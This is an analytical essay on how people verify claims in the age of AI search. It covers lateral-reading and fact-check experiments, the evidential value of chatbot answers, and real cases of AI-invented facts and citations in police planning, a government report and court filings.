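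Even after the lessons, the students got full marks on only about one item in four. The scores depended on what the students wrote, and the lessons may have taught some of them to mention searches they would otherwise have made without comment. The final test came about two weeks after the last lesson, and Brodsky and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted longer.

An online course produced a similar improvement with less teaching. In *Lateral reading*, Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) added four one-hour modules to a five-week nutrition course and tested 87 students before and after. Their average score rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. One question asked whether a website that rejects the scientific consensus on climate change was trustworthy. Three students looked beyond the site before the modules, and 67 did afterwards. But only 36 of those 67 had good reasons to doubt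 the site, while the other 31 either trusted it or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. Both sections of the course took the modules, so the study had no control group, and nobody tested the students again later.

Of the three studies, a trial in a US city's high schools has the strongest design. It randomly assigned whole groups of students to lessons or to ordinary teaching. According to *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, a summary of the trial, students who had the lessons became significantly better at judging websites. The summary does not give the size of the gain or how long it lasted. Together, the three studies are good evidence that a few hours of teaching can change what students do in the following weeks, but they do not show whether the habit lasts after a course ends.

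### When searching raises belief in false news

Searching for more information can also mislead people. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer. The researchers encouraged some participants to search online before deciding, and required it in the last experiment.

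Searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles in all five experiments. It often made them more likely to believe true ones as well, so its value depends on how it changes discernment, which is how much more a person believes true claims than false ones. The next table gives changes in percentage points. The last column is the effect on true articles minus the effect on false ones.

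| Experiment | Change in share who rated false articles true | Change in share who rated true articles true | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searchers compared with non-searchers | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
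| 5. As 1, with Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15 | about +4 |

Most of the changes in discernment could be due to chance, and they differ in direction. The experiments therefore show that searching made people more likely to believe articles, but provide weaker evidence that it made them worse at telling true from false. Among true articles, searching raised belief most in those from low-quality outlets. In the first experiment, it raised belief in these by 10.5 points, compared with 4.5 points for true articles from mainstream outlets. People seem to have treated similar coverage as confirmation, which matters most when they don't already trust the outlet.

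In the second experiment, 17.6 percent of the people who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8 percent of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to "false".

### The role of poor search results

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the top ten Google results each searcher saw. Of the people who looked up a false article, 38 percent saw at least one news site that NewsGuard rated unreliable, compared with 15 percent of those who looked up a true one. Belief in false articles was higher among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites than among people who had not searched, but it was no higher among people who saw only highly rated sites. Aslett and colleagues did not assign the results at random, so people who got poor results may have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew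 about the web.

This pattern is consistent with data voids. Low-quality outlets often copy each other's stories, and reliable ones may never cover a false story. The wording of the search also matters. One article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included the phrase "engineered famine", 63 percent returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did.

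About 9 percent of searches used the article's headline or web address, and 77 percent of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21 percent of other searches. By these figures, about 26 percent of all searches returned an unreliable site (0.09 × 77 + 0.91 × 21). Telling people not to paste in headlines would help only a little, because the share would fall only to 21 percent even if their searches returned unreliable sites no more often than the others.

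These findings are compatible with the success of lateral reading. Aslett and colleagues tested untrained people on new articles, often before anyone had published a fact-check, whereas students in the teaching studies practised on examples for which a search could find good evidence. Lateral readers also look for different things, such as who runs an outlet, which they can usually find out even when a story is an hour old. They look over the search results before choosing one. Leaving a page is not enough, since the 31 students in the nutrition course who left the climate website still misjudged it.

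"Look it up" is therefore incomplete advice. It would be better to tell people to look up the outlet first, search for the event in neutral words, and withhold judgment if the only pages that confirm the story come from outlets they cannot vouch for. This follows from the evidence, but none of these studies tested that exact advice on breaking news.

### People who see a model's verdict

A chatbot could spare people some of these difficulties by disputing a false premise, but the first major experiment on AI fact-checks was discouraging. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or by people, while others saw only the headlines. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points,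 while ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance.

ChatGPT recognised 18 of the 20 false headlines. Of the 20 true ones, it called three true and four false and was unsure about 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, puts its accuracy at 52 percent, counting "unsure" as wrong. People followed some of its mistakes. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, though there were only two such headlines. Human fact-checks helped mainly by raising belief in true headlines, where ChatGPT was weakest. Current models can search and can recognise far more true claims, so the experiment is now best read as evidence about a weak fact-checker.

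He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.1 with live web search. In two experiments with 705 Americans in total, people rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, before and after discussing each one with a chatbot. They set up one chatbot to lean left and one to lean right, gave them different news sources, and told both to consult fact-checking sites where possible. The chatbots judged between 80 and 91 percent of headlines correctly. The table shows how much average trust changed, with the first experiment's figure before the second's.

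| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust in true headlines | Change in trust in false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.93, +1.09 | −0.78, −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96, −1.02 | +0.45, +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63, +0.19 | −0.49, −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, it swayed people about as much as when it correctly called one true. People were less swayed when it called a false headline true. The chatbot's politics made little difference, even though most participants noticed them. The main exception was that a chatbot with politics far from the user's raised trust less when it confirmed a true headline that was also far from the user's views.

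Some features of the experiments probably made the chatbots look more useful than they would be in daily life. The false headlines came from sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, so the chatbots could often find a published fact-check. Everyone had to consult the chatbot before rating a headline again, and no group rated the headlines twice without it, so some people may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected them to.

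People working with a model can also do better than the model alone. In *CANDY* (2025), a test with 140 Chinese claims, GPT-4o was 78 percent accurate on claims from before its training cutoff and 71 percent on later ones. People who used it scored 79 to 85 percent on the earlier claims, depending on their education, and 74 to 83 percent on the later ones. With a version that could search the web, they scored 77 to 87 percent on the later claims. Every group did better than GPT-4o alone, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

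The smaller *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) compared people with an AI checker on claims in data-driven articles. Of 79 verdicts, the checker agreed with the researchers on 71 percent and participants agreed with them on 76 percent, a difference too small to show which did better. One claim was impossible to verify. Participants identified it as unverifiable in three of five attempts, but the checker never did. One participant stopped using the checker after its first mistake, while some with less experience of data were happy to rely on its verdicts.

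### How an accurate assistant can lower discernment

An assistant that is right most of the time can still make a careful reader less accurate. Suppose a reader judges 100 claims, half of them true, with an assistant that correctly judges 80 percent of the true claims and 80 percent of the false ones. The reader accepts all of the assistant's correct verdicts. The rows of the table differ in how accurate the reader is without the assistant and how many of its wrong verdicts the reader accepts.

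| Reader | Wrong verdicts accepted | True and false claims believed without help | True and false claims believed with help | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | All | 60% and 40% | 80% and 20% | 20 → 60 |
| Strong | All | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 80 → 60 |
| Strong | Half | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | 80 → 80 |
| Strong | One in five | 90% and 10% | 96% and 4% | 80 → 92 |

A reader who accepts everything the assistant says will be exactly as accurate as the assistant. This greatly improves the weak reader's accuracy but lowers that of the strong reader, who would have judged 90 percent of the claims correctly alone. The strong reader gains only by rejecting more than half of the assistant's mistakes.

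Accuracy can also differ between true and false claims. An assistant that calls everything false can score well when most of the claims are false, but anyone who follows it will reject every claim and fail to distinguish true ones from false ones. ChatGPT 3.5 had a milder form of this problem.

The results from GPT-5.1 resemble the first row. If trust changed as it did in the first experiment, an assistant that judged 90 percent of both true and false headlines correctly would widen the gap in trust between them by about 1.4 points on the five-point scale. The gap would shrink only if the assistant's accuracy fell below about 45 percent. This is a rough calculation, because people would probably stop following an assistant that was wrong so often. It also describes the average participant, so people who were already good at judging headlines could still be harmed.

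People find it hard to tell which of a model's verdicts to reject. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. They could somewhat distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, but they still followed most of the wrong ones. These were the questions on which the model most needed help, and not all of them involved fact-checking.

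In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87 percent of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some still relied too heavily on the chatbot. A few checked its answers by asking the same chatbot. People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it had a warm conversational style.

### Citations and trust

Links that should help readers find an assistant's mistakes also raise trust among people who never open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People trusted an answer more when it had links, and invented or broken links raised their trust as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. Links clearly raised trust on only three of the nine questions.

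Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the model was in each passage. The highlighting lowered trust, even when some of it indicated high confidence. Developers who want people to trust their products therefore have more reason to add links than to display uncertainty.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the team had picked them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have revealed problems with the citations, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check.

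In ordinary use, people rarely open the sources that AI answers cite. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing by 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18 percent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source it cited in about 1 percent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15 percent for pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing an overview.

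The 1 percent figure covers every kind of search, including many whose answers nobody would need to verify. The team could count clicks only on the first three sources. It collected the overviews in April, and some may have differed from the ones people had seen. Even if the figure were several times higher, most readers would never see whether a source supports the answer.

People rarely open sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. The students opened references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12 percent, and hovered over them at a rate of about 22 percent. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, but the result agrees with the browsing data.

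Showing people the evidence seems to work better than giving them a link to it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people engaged more with sources that opened inside the answer, such as from a drop-down button. It also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that people who verified sources were better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on it too much. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who assessed AI verdicts said they used the evidence more than the verdict and, in most cases, more than the model's explanation. But the evidence did not name its sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of quality. They would have needed lateral reading to find out whether the numbers came from a reliable source.

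The convenience of AI search discourages checking, but it also saves time. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes two randomised experiments in which AI search halved the time people spent on a task, with about the same accuracy as ordinary search when the model was right. The time saved may be worth the reduced checking when a question is harmless, but people looking up a voting deadline could use some of that time to open the official page.

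### AI-written warnings about election rumours

Models can also help before anyone asks a question, by prebunking: warning people about a false claim and explaining what is wrong with it before they encounter it in full. The Caltech-led study *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written prebunking on 5,432 registered US voters just before the 2024 presidential election.

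GPT-4o wrote the material, which was about either non-citizen voting or errors in voter rolls, such as dead people still registered to vote. About nine in ten participants discussed it with a chatbot, and the rest read an article. A comparison group got AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that made the false claims and rated their agreement with each rumour from 0 to 10. About a week after the election, 4,385 people answered the same questions again.

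| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10 | Effect at once | Effect after the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours that the material addressed | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other subject | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (could be chance) |

The effects on rumours were small but lasted at least a week or two, and they extended to claims the material did not cover. The effect on the other subject looked larger, but the difference could be due to chance. Either way, the result is more useful than a correction that works for only one rumour. Confidence in the count rose briefly, but partisan reactions to the election result then outweighed the effect. Republicans, for example, became much more confident once their candidate had won.

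The treatment might have lowered belief in rumours simply by making people cynical. The study did not check this by measuring belief in a matching set of true claims, but the brief rise in confidence in the election counts against it. Articles seemed to work about as well as chatbots, though only 624 people were in the article group, so the study could have missed a modest difference. In earlier work, the same researchers found no evidence that AI-written articles of this kind were less effective than human-written ones.

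The researchers had built the material around checked facts about elections, so the participants did not have to judge whether GPT-4o was right. The result is therefore a better guide to what an election office could do with a model than to what happens when a voter questions a chatbot alone. The facts also seem to matter more than who presents them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, conversations with a model that argued from evidence reduced false beliefs equally well whether the researchers described it as an AI tool or a human expert. However, He and colleagues cite a preliminary 2026 study in which models were as effective at increasing belief in conspiracies as at reducing it.

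## Whether a model's answer counts as evidence

People who read an AI answer without opening its links treat the answer itself as evidence. One argument for doing so is that a statement is evidence for a claim if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Language models are usually right, so their answers would count as evidence.

The first premise is a standard definition that admits even very weak evidence. The second holds for many everyday questions. But the conclusion does not follow from them. If 95 of 100 claims are true and a model answers "yes" to all 100, it is right 95 percent of the time. Its answers are still not evidence, because it would have answered "yes" to each claim whether or not the claim was true.

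### How much a "yes" is worth

What matters is how often a model affirms true claims compared with how often it affirms false ones. Take an invented model that affirms 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, and a user who thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Among 100 such claims, the model would affirm 45 of the 50 true ones and 15 of the 50 false ones. Of its 60 "yes" answers, 45 would be right, so after a "yes" the user should be 75 percent confident. The general rule is

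odds after a "yes" = odds before × (share of true claims affirmed / share of false claims affirmed)

This model accepts 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, so a "yes" moves even odds to 3 to 1 that the claim is true. A "no" is stronger evidence, because the model rejects only 10 percent of true claims but 70 percent of false ones. A "no" moves even odds to 1 to 7, a 12.5 percent probability that the claim is true.

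A "yes" can lose most of its value in common situations. The rates in this table are also invented.

| Situation | True claims affirmed | False claims affirmed | Probability before | Probability after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 90% | 30% | 50% | 75% |
| Surprising claim | 90% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| Rare fact | 60% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| Leading question | 95% | 60% | 50% | 61% |

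The model's "yes" meets the definition of evidence in every row, but it is very useful only in the first. People often ask about a claim because it surprised them, so surprising claims matter.

Average accuracy hides a model's weakness on rare facts, such as the name of a county election clerk. If nine in ten test questions were ordinary and one in ten concerned a rare fact, the model would affirm 87 percent of true claims and 32 percent of false ones overall. Those averages would justify 73 percent confidence in a claim the model affirmed. For a claim about the clerk's name, the right figure is 55 percent, but the user could not tell this from the wording of the answer.

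A leading question, such as "The council closed the office in March, didn't it?", makes a "yes" more likely whether or not the claim is true. A "no" to such a question is slightly stronger evidence than a "no" to a neutral question, because the wording favoured a "yes".

### A second model

Many people check one chatbot by asking another. If the second has the same rates and makes its mistakes independently, a second "yes" multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Independently means that, among false claims, the second model is no more likely to answer "yes" where the first did.

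If a second model always gives the same answer as the first, the probability that the claim is true stays at 75 percent. Real pairs of models probably fall somewhere between this and full independence. If the second model affirms 95 percent of the true claims and 70 percent of the false ones that the first has affirmed, its "yes" raises the probability only to about 80 percent. Models are trained on much of the same text and often retrieve the same pages, so their errors are likely to overlap to some extent.

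If two models give the same specific detail, such as a date, that is stronger evidence than if both answer "yes", because two models guessing at a date would seldom pick the same one. They might still match because both drew on the same wrong page, which is a good reason to look for that page instead of asking a third model.

### Testimony, instruments and tips

In a likelihood calculation, an answer is a signal, like an instrument reading. People often believe one another for a further reason. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth, and that this assurance is itself a reason to believe it. Moran was writing about people, but if he is right, a chatbot can testify only if it can take responsibility for what it says, and it is hard to see how current chatbots could.

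Jennifer Lackey argues that people learn from a speaker's words rather than from the speaker's beliefs. In an example from her *Learning from Words* (2008), a teacher who rejects evolution teaches it accurately, and her pupils gain knowledge from statements she does not believe. If reliable statements can pass on knowledge without the speaker's belief, a model's lack of beliefs would not by itself disqualify its answers as evidence.

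In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller propose a category of "quasi-testimony" for devices that can fill part of a human speaker's role. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn are stricter in *AI Assertion*. They argue that an asserter must produce output whose function is to describe the world, and must be subject to sanctions from others. On their account, a model trained to be accurate may meet the first condition but fails the second.

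Lackey's approach seems more useful for a reader deciding what to believe, since a reliable answer is valuable whoever or whatever produced it. The ability to sanction someone matters more when an institution publishes a claim, because somebody has to answer for it. A person who copies a model's answer into a report is then the one asserting it.

| Kind of evidence | Why people rely on it | How a model's answer differs |
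|---|---|---|
| Human testimony | The witness observed something, can answer questions about it and may pay for a lie | The model observed nothing, and its account of where it got a fact is one more generated answer |
| Instrument reading | Someone has measured its errors against known values, and they stay about the same | Errors vary with the topic, the wording and the version of the model |
| Tip | It points an investigator towards better evidence | It sounds finished, so people are less inclined to investigate |

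A model's answers can be treated more like an instrument's readings if someone measures how often the model is wrong. An election office could ask a chatbot several hundred questions about filing deadlines, compare the answers with the official list and publish the error rates. Those rates would apply to similar questions about deadlines until the developer changed the model. Few users have such rates for the kind of question they are asking, so a model's answer is usually more like a tip to an investigator. A good tip can be very valuable, but an investigator who has found the record uses that as the evidence.

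### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police treated a chatbot's answer as fact while planning for a match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in November 2025. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on such events, had decided to exclude the away fans. The police then wrote in a report to the group that Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. The two clubs played no such match. Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, records in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee traced the sentence to Microsoft's Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

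The dates of the first three steps below come from a letter to MPs from the force's chief constable (Guildford, 2026), and the date of the meeting comes from Cooke.

| Date | What happened | A check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The intelligence manager used Copilot to research Maccabi's last UK match, and the result went by email to the silver commander, who planned the operation | Look up either club's past results |
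| By 17 September | The match entered the commander's plan and a briefing to senior officers | Ask where each fact came from |
| 23 October | The match appeared in the written report | Have someone outside the planning team verify every statement |
| 24 October | The advisory group considered the report | Ask the police for their source |

By late October, one Copilot answer had made its way into an email, a plan, a briefing and a report. Because all four documents repeated the same answer, their agreement was no more evidence than the first document alone. Cooke found that some of the report's material had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the officer in charge of intelligence had no part in preparing the report. That was a serious lapse, but proper routing might not have caught the error, since the intelligence manager had introduced it.

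The advisory group seems not to have heard of the invented match before it decided on the ban on 16 October. Cooke found that the police's oral briefing that day did not contain the errors that later appeared in the written report. But the match was already in the silver commander's plan, and Cooke wrote that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose to recommend the ban. The match may have influenced the police's advice, though neither inquiry established how much. Computing's headline, *West Midlands police admit AI error* "behind decision to ban" fans, still suggests a more direct link than the evidence supports. The written report mattered when the group reconsidered the ban on 24 October, in a review its chair had described as wholly fresh.

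Other AI output did reach the group before the ban. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. According to the letter, "people were thrown into the river". Dutch police told Cooke of one person who went into a canal, a Maccabi supporter apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The MPs relied partly on confidential evidence, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which claims came from Copilot or how much they influenced the decision.

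Both inquiries concluded that confirmation bias had affected the force's assessment of the fans. The MPs also criticised the advisory group for not challenging the police enough, although the events in Amsterdam were on the public record.

The case also shows the limits of human testimony. Guildford twice told the MPs that the force had not used AI to find the match, and the second time he said it came from a Google search. The MPs accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised him for not finding out. His position gave his answer authority even though he did not know what his staff had done. Unlike a chatbot, he could ask them, correct the record under his own name and face consequences. In August 2026, the police watchdog IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from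 AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, but it has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

### Invented sources in a government report

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review a system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. The department agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI for what looked like clerical work, summarising a court case and completing and formatting citations, and later acknowledged that this had probably contributed to errors.

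The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist. It also attributed a quotation to a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that contains neither the quotation nor those paragraphs. The case number in the report belongs to an unrelated migration case.

Emails that DEWR later released show an early missed opportunity. On 1 July, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken footnote links, described as "formatting issues". Several were broken because a stray space had split the address, but three led to "page not found" errors. A dead link does not prove that a source is invented, but it is a good reason to search for the title and then check other references. Opening the court order would have exposed the invented quotation in minutes.

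Fortune (2025) reported that a reader outside the project, the Sydney University health and welfare law researcher Chris Rudge, had alerted the media to fabricated references. When a journalist asked about them in August, Deloitte drafted a reply saying that the content of each article was accurate and that a few titles did not fully match. Five days later, the journalist raised the false court quotation.

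The department then checked the references one by one. It noticed that one footnote gave the wrong number for a Commonwealth Ombudsman report, but passed the same wrong number as accurate 32 footnotes later. Deloitte replaced the missing Crawford book with a real chapter that she had co-written.

Deloitte maintained that none of the corrections affected its findings. It may be right, since the review also drew on interviews, documents and code. But if a firm can replace a source without changing its argument, the original citation was not supporting that argument as readers would expect. Each replacement also needs its own check, because a real chapter by the right author may not support the sentence that cites it.

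The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of A$97,587, and complained that the firm had not told it AI was the cause of the errors. Deloitte (2025) apologised that October and accepted that staff had not followed its review processes. The corrected version needed correcting again in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

### Invented cases in court

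Lawyers have been getting into trouble for trusting a model's answers since at least 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two of them over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge said that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on material invented by AI. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). The total was about 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so it grew by about five cases a day between those dates. Some of that growth may come from better reporting, since Charlotin invites readers of *AI Hallucination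 Cases* to send in cases he has missed.

The count cannot give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings use AI. It covers decisions rather than punishments, and leaves out any invented case that no judge noticed. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 cases found that the great majority of the lawyers involved worked alone or in small firms.

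Counts of AI hallucination cases in the UK depend heavily on what they include. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 by including suspected as well as confirmed cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 in England and Wales in 2026, but it searched only published judgments and included other problems with AI. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarising the Guardian's report of that search, describes a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister relied on an invented ruling. In another case, a police officer asked Copilot to turn a transcript into a victim's statement that would make a judge "weep". A statement is supposed to be the witness's own account, so this would have been a problem even if the facts were correct.

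Courts have responded to false AI citations with fines, removal from cases and new rules. A New York judge ended a case by ruling against a lawyer's side and ordered him to pay almost $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A Florida appeals court counted at least 46 hallucinations in another lawyer's filings, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule requiring filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

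The person who signs the filing is responsible for checking it first, and can do so by looking up each case in a court database and reading the passage. This is necessary even with specialist software. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. If the signer skips this check, the opposing side has a copy of the filing and a strong reason to look for mistakes. The Birmingham advisory group and the Australian department had no such opponent checking their work. The number of court cases may therefore be large partly because courts are unusually good at catching the error.

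### Asking a chatbot about its maker

A subtler mistake concerns a reply from Google's AI search. States United's researchers had asked why it had replaced its written election summaries with lists of links, and one of the reasons in the reply was to make AI search easier to monetise.

States United first reports this as the product's reply. In its recommendations, it calls the reply a platform's "stated rationale" and a "transparent acknowledgment" of commercial aims. In its conclusion, it writes that the company "describes its AI changes" as a way to make money, though nobody at Google had told the researchers that.

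A model has three possible sources for such an answer, and none gives it special access to its maker's reasons. Its training text probably ends before the change and is unlikely to include the company's private discussions. Hidden instructions from the developer might require it to show only links without including the reason. A web search might find articles about Google's motives, but then the evidence is the articles, whose writers may be speculating. If none of these sources supplies the reason, the model can still produce a plausible explanation from general knowledge of the search business.

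By the earlier definition, the reply supports a commercial motive only if the model would be less likely to mention money when the motive was something else. Commentary on AI search discusses advertising and publishers so often that a model would probably mention them either way. If it mentioned them 80 percent of the time when the motive was commercial and 75 percent of the time when it was not, such a reply would raise a 50 percent probability of a commercial motive to only about 52 percent.

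The researchers could easily have tested this by asking the same product to explain a format change that never happened. If it had given equally fluent reasons, that would have shown that its original reply was very weak evidence.

Google may still have had a commercial motive. States United points out that links send users to other websites, where visits can generate advertising revenue. But its spot checks found that Google still showed summaries for questions on other subjects on the same days. This fits concern about wrong voting information better than a commercial motive, which would give Google little reason to start with elections. The evidence is weak, though, because the checks were informal and Google could have been testing the format on one subject first.

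Better evidence would come from the people who made the decision. Internal proposals and messages from before the change would show what they discussed, and product test results would show what they measured. Sworn testimony could help explain gaps in the documents. A public statement from Google would establish only the company's official explanation.

### When an error comes back as a source

A model may make up a claim that a person then publishes and a search engine indexes. When another user asks about the claim, they may receive an answer with a working link to that page. This is circular confirmation, because the page appears to support the answer independently even though its author got the claim from a model.

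In the earlier calculation, a reader who counts the page as a second independent source would raise their confidence from 75 to 90 percent, when it should stay at 75. This mistake is easy to make when the publisher is a police force or a government department, because people reasonably assume that such bodies have checked what they publish.

A published correction can also become a source for the error it corrects. In the letter, Cooke quotes the police's sentence about West Ham in full and then explains that the match never took place. If a search tool passed only the quotation to a model, the model could cite a government page as evidence for the invented match. Court decisions that list fake cases create a similar risk in legal databases.

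A checker has to find out where a page's author got a claim before treating the page as independent support for a model's answer. Publication dates help, since a page that first appeared after the answer may derive from it. An earlier page is not necessarily independent, because its author may have used a model too. If the page names a record, the checker can consult it. If the page names no source and its author cannot supply one, it should not count as a second piece of evidence.

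### Recording a lead

Someone who uses a model's answer only as a lead should record it separately from established facts. The record should include the exact question, the product and version, the date, whether web search was on, and the answer with its links. A later reader needs the exact wording to judge whether the question was leading, and needs the version because the same question may get a different answer after an update. The record should also state what the user has checked and what evidence would settle the claim.

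An entry for the Copilot search might have read as follows.

> On 5 September 2025, Copilot was asked for Maccabi Tel Aviv's most recent match in the UK and named one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. This answer is an unverified lead. It should be checked against both clubs' results for that date and should not be copied into the plan or any briefing.

The full entry would also include the exact prompt and a saved copy of the reply. If the results had confirmed the match, the plan could have cited them and left Copilot out. But they would have shown no match, so the entry would have stayed in the log as a failed lead, where a colleague who got the same answer from another chatbot could find it.
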